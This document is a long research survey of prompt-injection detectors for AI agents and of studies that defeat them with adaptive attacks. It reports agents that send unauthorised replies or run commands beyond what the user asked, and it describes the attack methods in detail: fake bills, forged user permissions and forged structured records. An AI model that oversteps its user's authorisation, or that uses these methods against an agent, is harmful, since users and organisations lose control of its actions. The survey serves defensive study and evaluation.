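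To build a detector, developers collect harmless prompts and known attacks, label each text, and train the model to separate them. In simplified form, if $h(x)$ is the list of numbers the model computes for text $x$, a final layer turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and the rest of the model to reduce a penalty, which is $-\ln p(x)$ for an attack and $-\ln(1 - p(x))$ for a harmless text. The penalty for an attack is about 0.1 if its score is 0.9 and about 2.3 if its score is 0.1.

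This procedure does not define an attack. The model learns whatever features separate the two collections, and the easiest to learn may be typical phrases, such as a demand to disregard earlier instructions. PIGuard is an attempt to correct one result of this, false alarms set off by a trigger word alone. The detector also usually scores the text without the user's request, so it cannot check whether the agent has a good reason to follow the instructions in the text.

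### Detectors with a hidden test

Some detectors test how a text affects a model rather than how it reads. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds on one such method, called known-answer detection. The system gives a separate language model an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the suspicious text. The text passes if the model repeats the key. Otherwise, the text has probably redirected the model, and the system flags it. The attacker cannot supply the key because the defender generates it at random (seven characters in the tests).

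With an ordinary language model, this method missed up to 21% of attacks written by optimisation programs, and for some tasks it flagged up to 10% of clean texts. DataSentinel therefore trains the testing model to be easier to hijack. A model that follows almost any instruction in the text will leave out the key more often when there is an injection, so the method catches more of them.

The training simulates a contest with an attacker. Let $g$ be the testing model, $f$ the model that does the user's task, $k$ the key and $y$ the output the attacker wants from $f$. The loss $\ell(a, m(x))$ is small when model $m$ is likely to answer $a$ after reading $x$. Leaving out the instructions that accompany each text, the aim is

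$$\min_g \left[ \operatorname*{avg}\; \max_{x_c} \Big( -\ell(k, g(x_c)) - \alpha\,\ell(y, f(x_c)) \Big) + \beta \operatorname*{avg}\; \ell(k, g(x_t)) \right]$$

where $x_c$ is a text with an injection, $x_t$ is a clean text, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The inner part is the attacker, who looks for a text that hijacks $f$ while $g$ still repeats the key. The outer part is the defender, who adjusts $g$ so that it loses the key on those texts and keeps it on clean ones. Training alternates between the two for several rounds. To save computing time, the simulated attacker changes only a short string placed before the injection, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it weaker.

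DataSentinel assumes that a real attacker knows everything about the system except the key. It missed few or none of the 35,700 texts with injections, which covered nine published attacks, and its false positive rate was close to zero. It also did well against three adaptive attacks. The tests used language tasks such as spam detection and summarising, without an agent or tools.

DataSentinel's designers admit that it can miss attacks that leave the user's task unchanged. Suppose the user wants to know whether a message is spam, and the attacker wants the answer "not spam". The attacker can alter the message so that the model does its assigned task but gets it wrong. The text then contains no competing instruction to make the testing model omit the key.

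MELON, also from 2025, detects injections by running the agent twice. Suppose a user asks who is attending a meeting, and the calendar entry contains an injection asking the agent to send an email. MELON records the tool calls from the normal run, then runs the agent again with the user's request replaced by one to summarise what the tools returned. Writing a summary doesn't require sending an email, so if the same email call appears in both runs, it probably came from the calendar entry. The method depends on the attacker not anticipating the second request.

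### Twelve defences and a well-equipped attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Six were detectors: DataSentinel, MELON, PromptGuard, PIGuard, a classifier from the company Protect AI, and Google's Model Armor. The other six changed the model's prompt or its training. Two of these were designed to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a harmful answer.

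The study used four kinds of attack. Gradient methods use a model's internal workings to calculate which changes of wording will help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it when its text does well. In a search attack, a language model keeps rewriting the most promising candidates. For the human attacks, more than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues used gradients on only one jailbreak defence, reinforcement learning on DataSentinel, and search and human attacks on the other five detectors.

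The search attack ran on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 attempts at each. After every attempt, the attacking program received the agent's output, the detector's confidence score and whether the detector had flagged the text. A second language model also graded each attempt from 1 to 10, because success or failure alone does not show which failed attempts came closest.

The table gives the results for an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column covers only successful attacks.

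| Detector | Tasks completed without an attack | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median attempts until success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced even the static attack's success, so their poor results against the search attack are unsurprising. PIGuard's results are more informative because it stopped every static attack, which would have looked like complete protection in an ordinary test, but the search attack still succeeded 71% of the time.

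PIGuard still gave some protection. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, it reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 49%, while PromptGuard made no difference. But PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would still protect the agent after being tuned to a practical false positive rate.

In the competition, people wrote injections by hand while watching the agent's reasoning and tool calls, without knowing whether a defence was running. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program tried, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the program had one run. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

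Most individual submissions failed. In the PromptGuard challenge, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. For some models the rate was higher with PromptGuard than without it, but the detector may not be the reason. Participants varied in skill and effort, and many kept submitting after they had found an injection that worked, because shorter injections earned more points.

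The detectors with hidden tests did no better. Against MELON, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases with Llama 3.3 70B, even though the attacker knew nothing about the second run. Some injections happened to work only when the agent had the user's real request, so the second run, which lacks that request, did not detect them. An attacker who knew the full design wrote text whose effect depended on the agent's current task, and succeeded in 95% of cases.

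For DataSentinel, the study used two of its own test tasks, judging whether a text is positive and judging whether it is spam. The model was instructed to do one, and the attacker tried to make it do the other. The attack worked in both directions. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, while the testing model kept repeating its key. The successful text redefined the task's terms so that the user's question became part of the attacker's. Liu and colleagues had claimed that DataSentinel resists adaptive attacks as long as the two tasks differ, as they did here.

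The attacking model's reward in this experiment depended partly on how likely the testing model was to repeat the key. An outsider could not measure that likelihood on someone else's system, but an attacker with a copy of the testing model could measure it using their own keys. DataSentinel's assumptions allow for an attacker who has such a copy.

### Injections that read like office procedure

Nasr and colleagues examined the texts that got through and found that many weren't obviously harmful and didn't openly try to override the user. They looked like ordinary business instructions, such as a company's record-keeping policy, a note from an event organiser, or a notice about a data error.

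A classifier that sees only the text must therefore either flag requests like these, along with a great deal of legitimate mail, or let the attack through. According to the study, detectors that lack context cannot catch such injections without many more false positives. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks.

The search program also tried encodings, other languages and unusual formats, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. The attacker's advantage came from many attempts and useful feedback.

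Researchers had seen this pattern before in image recognition. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how many defences for image classifiers did well against fixed attacks but failed against attacks tailored to them. A later study broke 13 more defences, even though their designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

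Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful but limited component, since they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The study left out designs such as CaMeL that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Attacks on these designs would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, so testing them would have revealed little.

### Whether such an attacker is realistic

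The 71% for PIGuard and the 90% or more for the other three classifiers come from an attacker who could see confidence scores and make 800 attempts. Someone who emails an injection to a stranger's assistant does not normally see a confidence score, may not even learn whether the assistant read the message, and is unlikely to get that many attempts at the same inbox.

*Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents*, which appeared in June 2026, calls this attacker "largely theoretical". Its introduction describes the earlier study as giving attackers white-box access, meaning access to a model's internal weights. This overstates the access behind the classifier results. The search program had the detector's scores and flags and the agent's output, but no weights, as the June paper later acknowledges.

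Meta and Protect AI publish their classifiers for anyone to download, so an attacker can score as many drafts as they like on their own computer. The attacker would still have to know or guess which detector the target uses, and the draft would have to mislead the agent too.

A principle from cryptography supports assuming the stronger attacker anyway. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and a defender can replace a key much more easily than a design. DataSentinel follows this principle by keeping only its key secret. An ordinary classifier has no secret key, so its protection against an informed attacker depends entirely on how well it has learned to judge text.

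A detector that only a well-funded group can get past would still protect most users most of the time. The aim of the June paper was to measure how well detectors work against less capable attackers.

### An attacker who learns only whether it worked

The paper presents AutoDojo, a program that adapts AgentDojo's fixed injections to whatever defence the agent has. Its attacker receives only the success rate of each injection, with no information about which defence is running or whether there is one.

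AutoDojo starts with injections from three existing attacks and ranks them by success. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then uses the ranking to propose reasons why some did better than others, and writes one new injection. AutoDojo tests the new injection and adds it to the ranking. After six rounds, it returns the best new injection.

Six rounds is a small budget, but it involves more than six attempts because AutoDojo tests each injection on every user task that reads the same item, such as a hotel review, and reports the average result. The language model also gets general advice about which writing styles tend to get past which types of defence. A real attacker could find that advice in published papers, but would have more trouble getting a reliable average from a stranger's agent.

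The study tested nine defences on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites. The table shows attack success for three of the study's five models, first with the static attack and then with AutoDojo's. DataFilter is a language model that tries to delete injected instructions and keep the rest of the text. DRIFT, like Progent, works out the permitted tool calls from the user's request and blocks others.

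| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% → 52.4% | 22.6% → 16.5% | 0.3% → 1.8% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% → 49.4% | 21.3% → 16.5% | 0.0% → 1.0% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% → 28.0% | 0.0% → 10.5% | 0.0% → 0.8% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% → 15.4% | 4.6% → 7.2% | 2.8% → 1.3% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% → 33.4% | 2.3% → 14.7% | 0.0% → 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% → 6.4% | 1.3% → 2.8% | 0.3% → 1.5% |
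| Progent | 8.2% → 7.7% | 2.8% → 4.6% | 0.0% → 0.5% |

A modest attacker was thus able to get injections past PIGuard, which had a perfect score against static attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, injections revised by AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard 28.0% of the time. The two starting injections that came from more advanced attack methods succeeded at most 11.3% of the time, so the starting injections do not explain the result.

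Still, 28.0% is about half the success rate on the undefended agent, so PIGuard did reduce successful attacks. According to the paper's introduction, one classifier became almost as weak as no defence in the worst case. This may refer to the banking suite, where AutoDojo succeeded 56.3% of the time against PIGuard, but it does not fit the combined result for the three suites. PIGuard also made agents worse at their ordinary work. With no attack under way, agents using it completed 33% to 47% of their tasks, compared with 63% to 90% without a defence.

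The attack success rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 are low in every row, including the one with no defence. A detector therefore has almost nothing left to stop, and a good score for the model and detector together is mostly due to the model. The low rates also reflect the small budget. AutoDojo describes its results as a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker can do.

In some rows the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. AutoDojo has to return a newly written injection, even if one of its starting texts was better. A real attacker could use whichever text worked best.

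### The fake bill again

Fixed rules leave a gap for fake bills that a detector might have filled. AutoDojo describes a case in which a user asks an agent running on GPT-4o-mini to pay a bill, and the attacker has put their own account number in the file. The detector, PIGuard, scores the file sentence by sentence and removes whatever it flags.

The static injection is an explicit message to the AI, and PIGuard removes most of it. AutoDojo's version looks like part of the bill, with a small fee and a notice of changed payment details. PIGuard passes it unchanged, and the agent pays the attacker. This version contains no message to the agent and no instruction to abandon the user's request, since the user asked the agent to pay according to the file.

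To test whether this holds more generally, the study sorted user tasks by how much they leave open. Some requests give every detail, such as the new postal address to save. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as the bill. In "action-open" requests, the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says, such as every task on a to-do list.

On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attacks against PIGuard, Protect AI and DataFilter succeeded 57% to 64% of the time on action-open tasks, which give outside text the most control over the agent, and 10% to 30% of the time on other tasks. CaMeL's kind of planning also handles action-open tasks badly.

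Progent and DRIFT did not show this gap. From many action-open requests, they infer that the agent only needs to read, so they block any payment or message, however the injection is worded. They would presumably also block legitimate payments and messages that a to-do list calls for. When there was no attack, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks completed by 18 to 30 percentage points on four of the five models.

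The low attack rates for these two systems may make them look slightly more secure than they are. Both call a language model while the agent works. To save money, AutoDojo developed its attacks with one such model in place and ran the final tests with another, so the attacks were not adapted to the exact system being tested.

A developer could train a detector on AutoDojo's injections, which the paper describes as worthwhile because the detector would learn to catch more varied attacks. But the attacker can then run the same six rounds against the new detector. DataSentinel's training already included a simulated attacker, and a different kind of attack still got through.

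### The first attempt and the fifteenth

Both studies let the attacker try again. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much each extra attempt helps the attacker when the model has no separate detector. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does a job such as reviewing expenses or drafting replies to support tickets, and an attacker controls part of the text it reads. Another language model plays the attacker for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defending model starts afresh each round.

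Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT-5.4, and 1.0% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Claude, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and were still rising. An abstract Jain and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the same range for the first round but 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds.

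More rounds give an attacker more chances both to get lucky and to learn. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues ran some contests in which the attacker could not see its earlier attempts or the replies to them. Both versions had 15 attempts. The attacker with a memory won 13 of 36 contests, and the one without won none. Thirty-six contests in three scenarios is a small sample, and the true success rate without memory could be almost 10%. Even so, learning from the replies mattered more here than repetition.

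In a separate experiment with Claude as the only attacker, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defending model could also remember earlier rounds, with 54 contests in each condition. This suggests that memory is a possible defence, but an assistant that handles each email with no record of similar failed attempts doesn't have it. Memory would also help less if the attacker practised on their own account and contacted the victim only once.

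Some of the attacks that the benchmark counts as successes are mild. The models had no tools, so an attack could only make them write forbidden text or state a wrong decision. In the support-ticket scenario, which accounts for 30 of the 108 successes, an attack counts as a success if a certain code appears in any drafted reply, including the reply to the attacker's own ticket. But a broader check that also counts protected text in places such as refusals gives 152 successes.

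Jain and colleagues also saved the sequences of attempts from 62 successful contests and replayed them unchanged. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same model, but in only 11.8% against a different model. Success against a different model varied greatly with the direction of transfer. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

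## When the same email can be harmless or an attack

A fake bill can get past a detector if it is worded like a real one. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that this problem is general because whether an email is an attack can depend on facts outside the email. They tested this with pairs of emails that differ in one clause.

### 4,200 pairs of emails

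A language model wrote the 4,200 pairs, which cover 15 kinds of office business, such as invoices, travel and recruiting. In one pair, a colleague in the contracts department sends the latest draft of a supplier agreement. The version that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call authority-asserting adds that, under the company's contracting framework, the user's email assistant already has permission to acknowledge such emails. The version they call neutral says that an automated reply from the assistant would be fine. They told the model to mention the assistant in both versions, keep the lengths within 15 words of each other and avoid the typical wording of injections.

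They then paired each email with two user requests. The restrictive request asks only for a summary, while the permissive one asks the assistant to reply if a reply is needed. The correct behaviour depends only on the request. Whichever version of the email the assistant reads, it should send nothing under the restrictive request and reply under the permissive one.

In the first test, two generations of Meta's detector scored all 8,400 emails without the requests or the assistant. Authority-asserting emails counted as attacks. The original Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. An AUROC of 0.43 means that the original scored a random neutral email above a random authority-asserting one slightly more often than the reverse.

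The second test measured how often an assistant sent a reply. It compared Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection.

| Model | Summary requested, neutral email | Summary requested, authority-asserting email | Reply requested, neutral email | Reply requested, authority-asserting email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
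| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Correct behaviour | 0% | 0% | about 100% | about 100% |

The false claim of authority made little difference, adding 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. Both models failed more seriously by answering emails the user had only asked them to summarise, and SecAlign, the safety-trained model, did this much more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have taught it to resist the usual wording of injections without teaching it what the user had authorised.

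The training also seems to have made the model worse at reporting attacks. In a separate test with 4,300 injections from the LLMail-Inject competition, the user asked for a summary and a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

The send rates may exaggerate the models' errors. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) let the assistant send emails when appropriate, including on the basis of common communication norms, and instructed it not to ask the user first. The language model that wrote the emails worked from a stricter description, in which the assistant does only what the user has explicitly asked. Some replies counted as violations may therefore be reasonable under the looser prompt. Newer models also do better on these emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in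 one of 150 sampled scenarios with a restrictive request (0.67%).

### Whether the test is fair to the detectors

According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the detector flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta removed the original version's separate "injection" label because it found that objective "too broad to be useful". On Meta's private jailbreak test, Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The paired emails exclude override wording by design, so the 0.59 comes from a task that Meta doesn't claim the detector can do.

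The original Prompt Guard's failure is harder to excuse, because Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* page illustrates the "injection" label with a request to recommend one product over all others, which also contains no override wording. But Meta warned that the same input can be harmless or malicious depending on how an application uses it, and advised developers to fine-tune the detector on their own data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apparently used both detectors as published.

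Fine-tuning would probably raise the scores, because the two versions of each email differ in wording. One claims that permission already exists and the other invites a reply. A near-chance AUROC shows that these detectors don't respond to that difference, but another detector might.

A detector that learned the difference would still flag every claim of prior permission, including the true ones that ordinary office work depends on. It also would have no information about whether the user had asked for a reply. The experiment identifies a kind of attack that a company should not expect Meta's detectors to catch, though it is a poor measure of how well Meta built them.

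### Five questions about one email

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse these attacks with Contextual Integrity, a privacy theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. In this theory, sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting. For example, a doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

Each norm has five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to an agent's actions as well as to disclosures. They treat an action as something that passes from the person who requests it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. The table shows how the five parameters apply to the contract email when the user has asked only for a summary.

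| Parameter | Question | The contract email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is making the request? | Someone writing as a colleague in the contracts department |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The same person, who would receive the acknowledgement |
| Subject | Whose information or interests are at stake? | The company's and the supplier's |
| Information type | What would the agent disclose or do? | Confirm that the user has received this draft |
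| Transmission principle | On what authority? | The user asked for a summary, but the email claims that company policy permits a reply |

The transmission principle corresponds to user delegation, which a text-only detector cannot check.

Known attacks often supply a false value for one of these parameters. For example, text that imitates a system message falsifies the sender, and an invented approval falsifies the transmission principle. An attacker can also leave all five unchanged and argue that the action is right anyway, perhaps because an important client is waiting and the company may lose the account.

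Contextual Integrity helps locate a disagreement but cannot settle which norm applies. Choosing the norm can be hard, even in the paper's own example. The permissive request asks the assistant to confirm receipt of "finalized contracts", but the email contains a draft that still needs sign-off. According to the paper, the assistant should reply, though a careful human assistant might hesitate.

Stating the norm explicitly can help a lot. In another of the paper's experiments, which had no attacker, a colleague's message asked for both an internal task the user had authorised and an external email the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the external email in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

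A record of earlier requests helps less consistently. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 300 tasks in which someone asked for more than their permissions allowed. Without history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 36.2%. When the agents had first seen permitted requests, the rates fell to 7.0% and 24.5%. But an attacker who can take part in the earlier exchanges could use them to make a later request look normal.

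### A false claim that matches a true one

If the contracting framework does let assistants acknowledge drafts, the email is accurate and a reply is helpful. But if the framework contains no such permission, an attacker who wants a written acknowledgement to use against the company can send exactly the same email. A rule that treats all such claims the same way will either block the genuine request or let the attack through.

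Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into a short proof. Let $w^+$ be a state of the world in which an action is appropriate, and $w^-$ one in which it serves an attacker. Let $O(w)$ be everything the agent has observed when it decides, including the conversation, its memory and the results of any checks. If $O(w^+) = O(w^-)$, the agent must take the action with the same probability $p$ in both states. It then carries out the attack with probability $p$ and blocks the appropriate action with probability $1-p$. These sum to 1, so

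$$\max(p,\ 1-p) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This result holds even for a larger classifier or a more intelligent agent, because it covers every way of deciding from the same observations. It would also apply to a human assistant who had only the email and the user's request.

The proof concerns one pair of indistinguishable situations and does not show how often such pairs occur or how much the errors matter. Suppose a share $q$ of identical emails are attacks, carrying out an attack costs $C_a$, and refusing a genuine request costs $C_r$. Acting has the lower expected cost if

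$$q\,C_a < (1-q)\,C_r.$$

If one such email in 1,000 is false, acting is better unless a wrongful action does at least 999 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That might justify acknowledging a draft but not sending out the salary file. The balance can also shift, because attackers who learn that the agent acts on such emails can send more of them, which raises $q$.

### Checking the claim through another channel

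The argument does not hold for claims the agent can verify. If the agent looks up the contracting framework and finds no such permission, its observations differ between the two situations, contrary to the proof's assumption. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this in an appendix and add that the theorem does not prove that an indistinguishable pair exists in every deployment. In the abstract, however, they make the stronger claim that an attacker can "always" construct a context in which a blocked action appears legitimate.

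Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each kind of verification covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones. They mention cryptographic proof of a sender's identity, asking the user, and comparing a claim with outside records. For the contract email, proof of identity would help only partly, because a real colleague can be mistaken about the framework or lose control of an account. Checking records works only if the company keeps its policies where the agent can find them. Asking the user works in principle for anything the user knows, but it makes the agent less autonomous. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision, though the proof does not establish this forecast.

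In their adaptive attack on an agent without verification, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to make another copy of itself send an unauthorised reply. The attacking copy had the target's system prompt and could make three series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. Emails that had worked on Claude also worked, unchanged, 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

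The most common method was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission. When an email merely said that the assistant had permission, Claude identified this as someone else's claim, but it treated permission in a forged user message as the user's own instruction. The user's actual request was in Claude's context throughout, but this alone did not protect it.

But ordinary software could check for this forgery by searching the user's sent mail, which would normally contain the earlier message if the user had written it. The tested agent had no such check, so the 96.7% applies to agents that must decide from the text. This check would sometimes reject a genuine message, such as one the user had deleted, and it wouldn't help against a false claim about company policy.

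The result of a check like this doesn't depend on how convincing the email is. CaMeL's isolation has the same benefit, but it also means the system ignores permission given in an email even when the permission is genuine.

OpenAI reached a similar view from attacks on its own products in March 2026, two months before the paper appeared. The staff-restructuring email that worked half the time on ChatGPT included a claim that the assistant was fully authorised to retrieve employee records. OpenAI says that "AI firewalling", in which a classifier stands between the agent and the outside world, does not usually catch such developed attacks, so it compares the classifier's task to detecting a lie. OpenAI gives no test results for this claim, though the paired emails support it.

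OpenAI treats the agent like a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and knows the worker may not catch every lie, so it limits the size of refunds to keep any single deception from costing too much. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person, but says using one will not always be feasible or affordable.

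### Detectors that receive the context

If missing context is the problem, the obvious solution is to supply it. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents with a single purpose, such as a recipe assistant that must refuse all other subjects. The detector, presented in July, looks for signs inside the model that a request conflicts with the developer's restrictions.

To set it up, the developer collects about 30 forbidden requests $x_i^+$ and 30 permitted ones $x_i^-$. Let $h_l(x)$ be the list of numbers that layer $l$ of the model computes by the end of request $x$. The average difference between the two groups gives a direction associated with breaking the restrictions:

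$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_l(x_i^+) - h_l(x_i^-)\right), \qquad s_l(x) = \frac{h_l(x)\cdot v_l}{\lVert v_l\rVert}$$

The score $s_l(x)$ measures how far a new request lies in that direction. PVDetector combines the scores from the most informative layers and flags the request if the total exceeds a threshold. The idea is that an attack may change the model's answer without fully removing the internal signal that marks the request as forbidden.

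On a recipe assistant built with three different models, PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of attacks and wrongly flagged between 0.34% and 2.68% of permitted requests. Prompt Guard 2 flagged no permitted requests but missed more than 90% of one type of attack. The test somewhat favoured PVDetector, because its designers built the attacks only from forbidden requests that the assistant had refused when asked plainly, which showed that the model could already recognise the conflict.

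PVDetector did face an adaptive attacker, who knew the whole design and used the model's gradients to search for text that would both succeed as an attack and lower the detector's score. PVDetector missed none of the 50 requests tested, though with so few requests the true miss rate could still be about 6%. The more the attacker concentrated on evading detection, the less often the attack worked on the assistant. Wang and colleagues tried only this gradient method, whereas the detectors in the study of twelve defences were beaten mostly by search programs and human attackers.

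These results may not carry over to the contract email. In PVDetector's tests, the attacker is the person using the assistant, and the developer had set the restrictions in advance. The recipe assistant's forbidden requests were plainly off the subject, such as a question about recycling. Two other assistants had finer restrictions. One must never reveal its own instructions, and the other, which monitors a factory's production line, may read data but not change it. PVDetector missed no attacks on either, though it wrongly flagged 3.67% of the permitted requests to the factory assistant. But acknowledging a contract is a normal task for an email assistant. It is wrong in this case because it goes beyond what the user asked for on that occasion, whereas PVDetector compares requests with the developer's standing restrictions.

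*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing the inbox problem because its detector receives the user's request along with the tool's output. The detector uses the model's attention, a measure of how strongly each word influences the processing of another, to sort the output into three classes: text without instructions, instructions that fit the request, and instructions that conflict with it. For example, a grammar tool's advice to use shorter sentences fits a request to improve an essay, so the detector should let it through.

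On a test set generated by GPT-4o, AlignSentinel's error rates for injections in tool outputs were at most about 1%, while Prompt Guard 2 missed 70% to 100% of them, depending on the subject area. A gradient-based adaptive attack made AlignSentinel miss slightly more injections, but those injections also became much less effective against the model. These results cover only attacks as Jia and colleagues define them, which are instructions that pull the agent away from the user's task. False bank details in a bill don't meet that definition if the user has asked the agent to pay the bill.

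*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate language model even more context: the user's task, the agent's proposed action, the passages that most influenced that action, and written rules about what counts as an injection. Selecting passages keeps an injection from getting lost in a long document. On AgentDojo's standard attacks, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to between 0% and 1%, while the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 73% to 71%.

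Written rules can cover cases that controls on data miss, such as an injection that adds an advertisement to an email going to the correct recipient. But applying them requires facts that the judge may not have. Under one of the paper's example rules, if the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, instructions from Alice are not an injection. The judge would then accept instructions from anyone who takes over Alice's account or fakes a message from her.

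### False data with no instruction to detect

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes agent data injection, an attack based on making text appear to come from someone else. When an agent opens an email, the tool returns a structured record. The mail service fills in the sender's address, which is normally reliable, and the sender writes the body. The attacker writes a body that imitates the structure of these records, so the model reads part of it as a second email from a trusted person. Ordinary software would still treat the whole text as one body, but a language model has no strict rule for where a field ends.

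Injected text can work without telling the agent to abandon its task. Choi and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on products including the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. A developer asks for the fix that a project's maintainer recommended, and the agent runs a command from a stranger's comment that appears to be the maintainer's. The agent is following the user's request but misidentifies who wrote the comment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

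Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to AgentDojo to compare them with its 935 standard injections, using an agent built with GPT-5.2. Without an added defence, the standard injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the data injections 49.1%. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the standard injections and none of the data injections.

A language model with the full context did little better. AlignmentCheck reads everything the agent has read and judges whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one. The actions did fit the request, so checking for fit was the wrong test. Choi and colleagues suggest training detectors to recognise forged records. That may help with forgeries that leave traces in the text, but not with a false figure on a bill, which leaves no such traces.

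Fixed measures stopped more of these attacks, at very different costs:

| Defence | Data injections succeeding | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1% through because a bug dropped the "untrusted" label from some values. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

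The defence with random field names is a simple way to verify a claim such as who sent an email. The mail service records the sender of each message, but when the model receives the whole record as text, it can't reliably distinguish the real sender field from a forged one. Ordinary code therefore adds a random string to each genuine field name, and the system prompt instructs the model to trust only fields that have it. An attacker who cannot guess the string cannot convincingly forge a sender. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list and did not depend on a particular field. For example, an attacker added an extra payment to a transaction history, and the agent included it in the total.

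## Why detector test scores mislead

A detector can score very well in its developers' tests and then do badly on text from other sources. *When Benchmarks Lie*, which Max Fomin of the security company Zenity presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, measures this drop in performance.

### Leaving out a whole source

Fomin collected about 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts. Fomin tested a probe, a classifier that scores a text by applying a simple formula to the numbers a language model computes while processing it.

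In an ordinary test, the probe trains on four-fifths of the texts and scores the rest, so every dataset contributes to both parts. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on all datasets but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUROC then fell to 0.912, which means that the probe ranked 8.8% of pairs of one attack and one harmless text in the wrong order, up from 0.4%. Across four language models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

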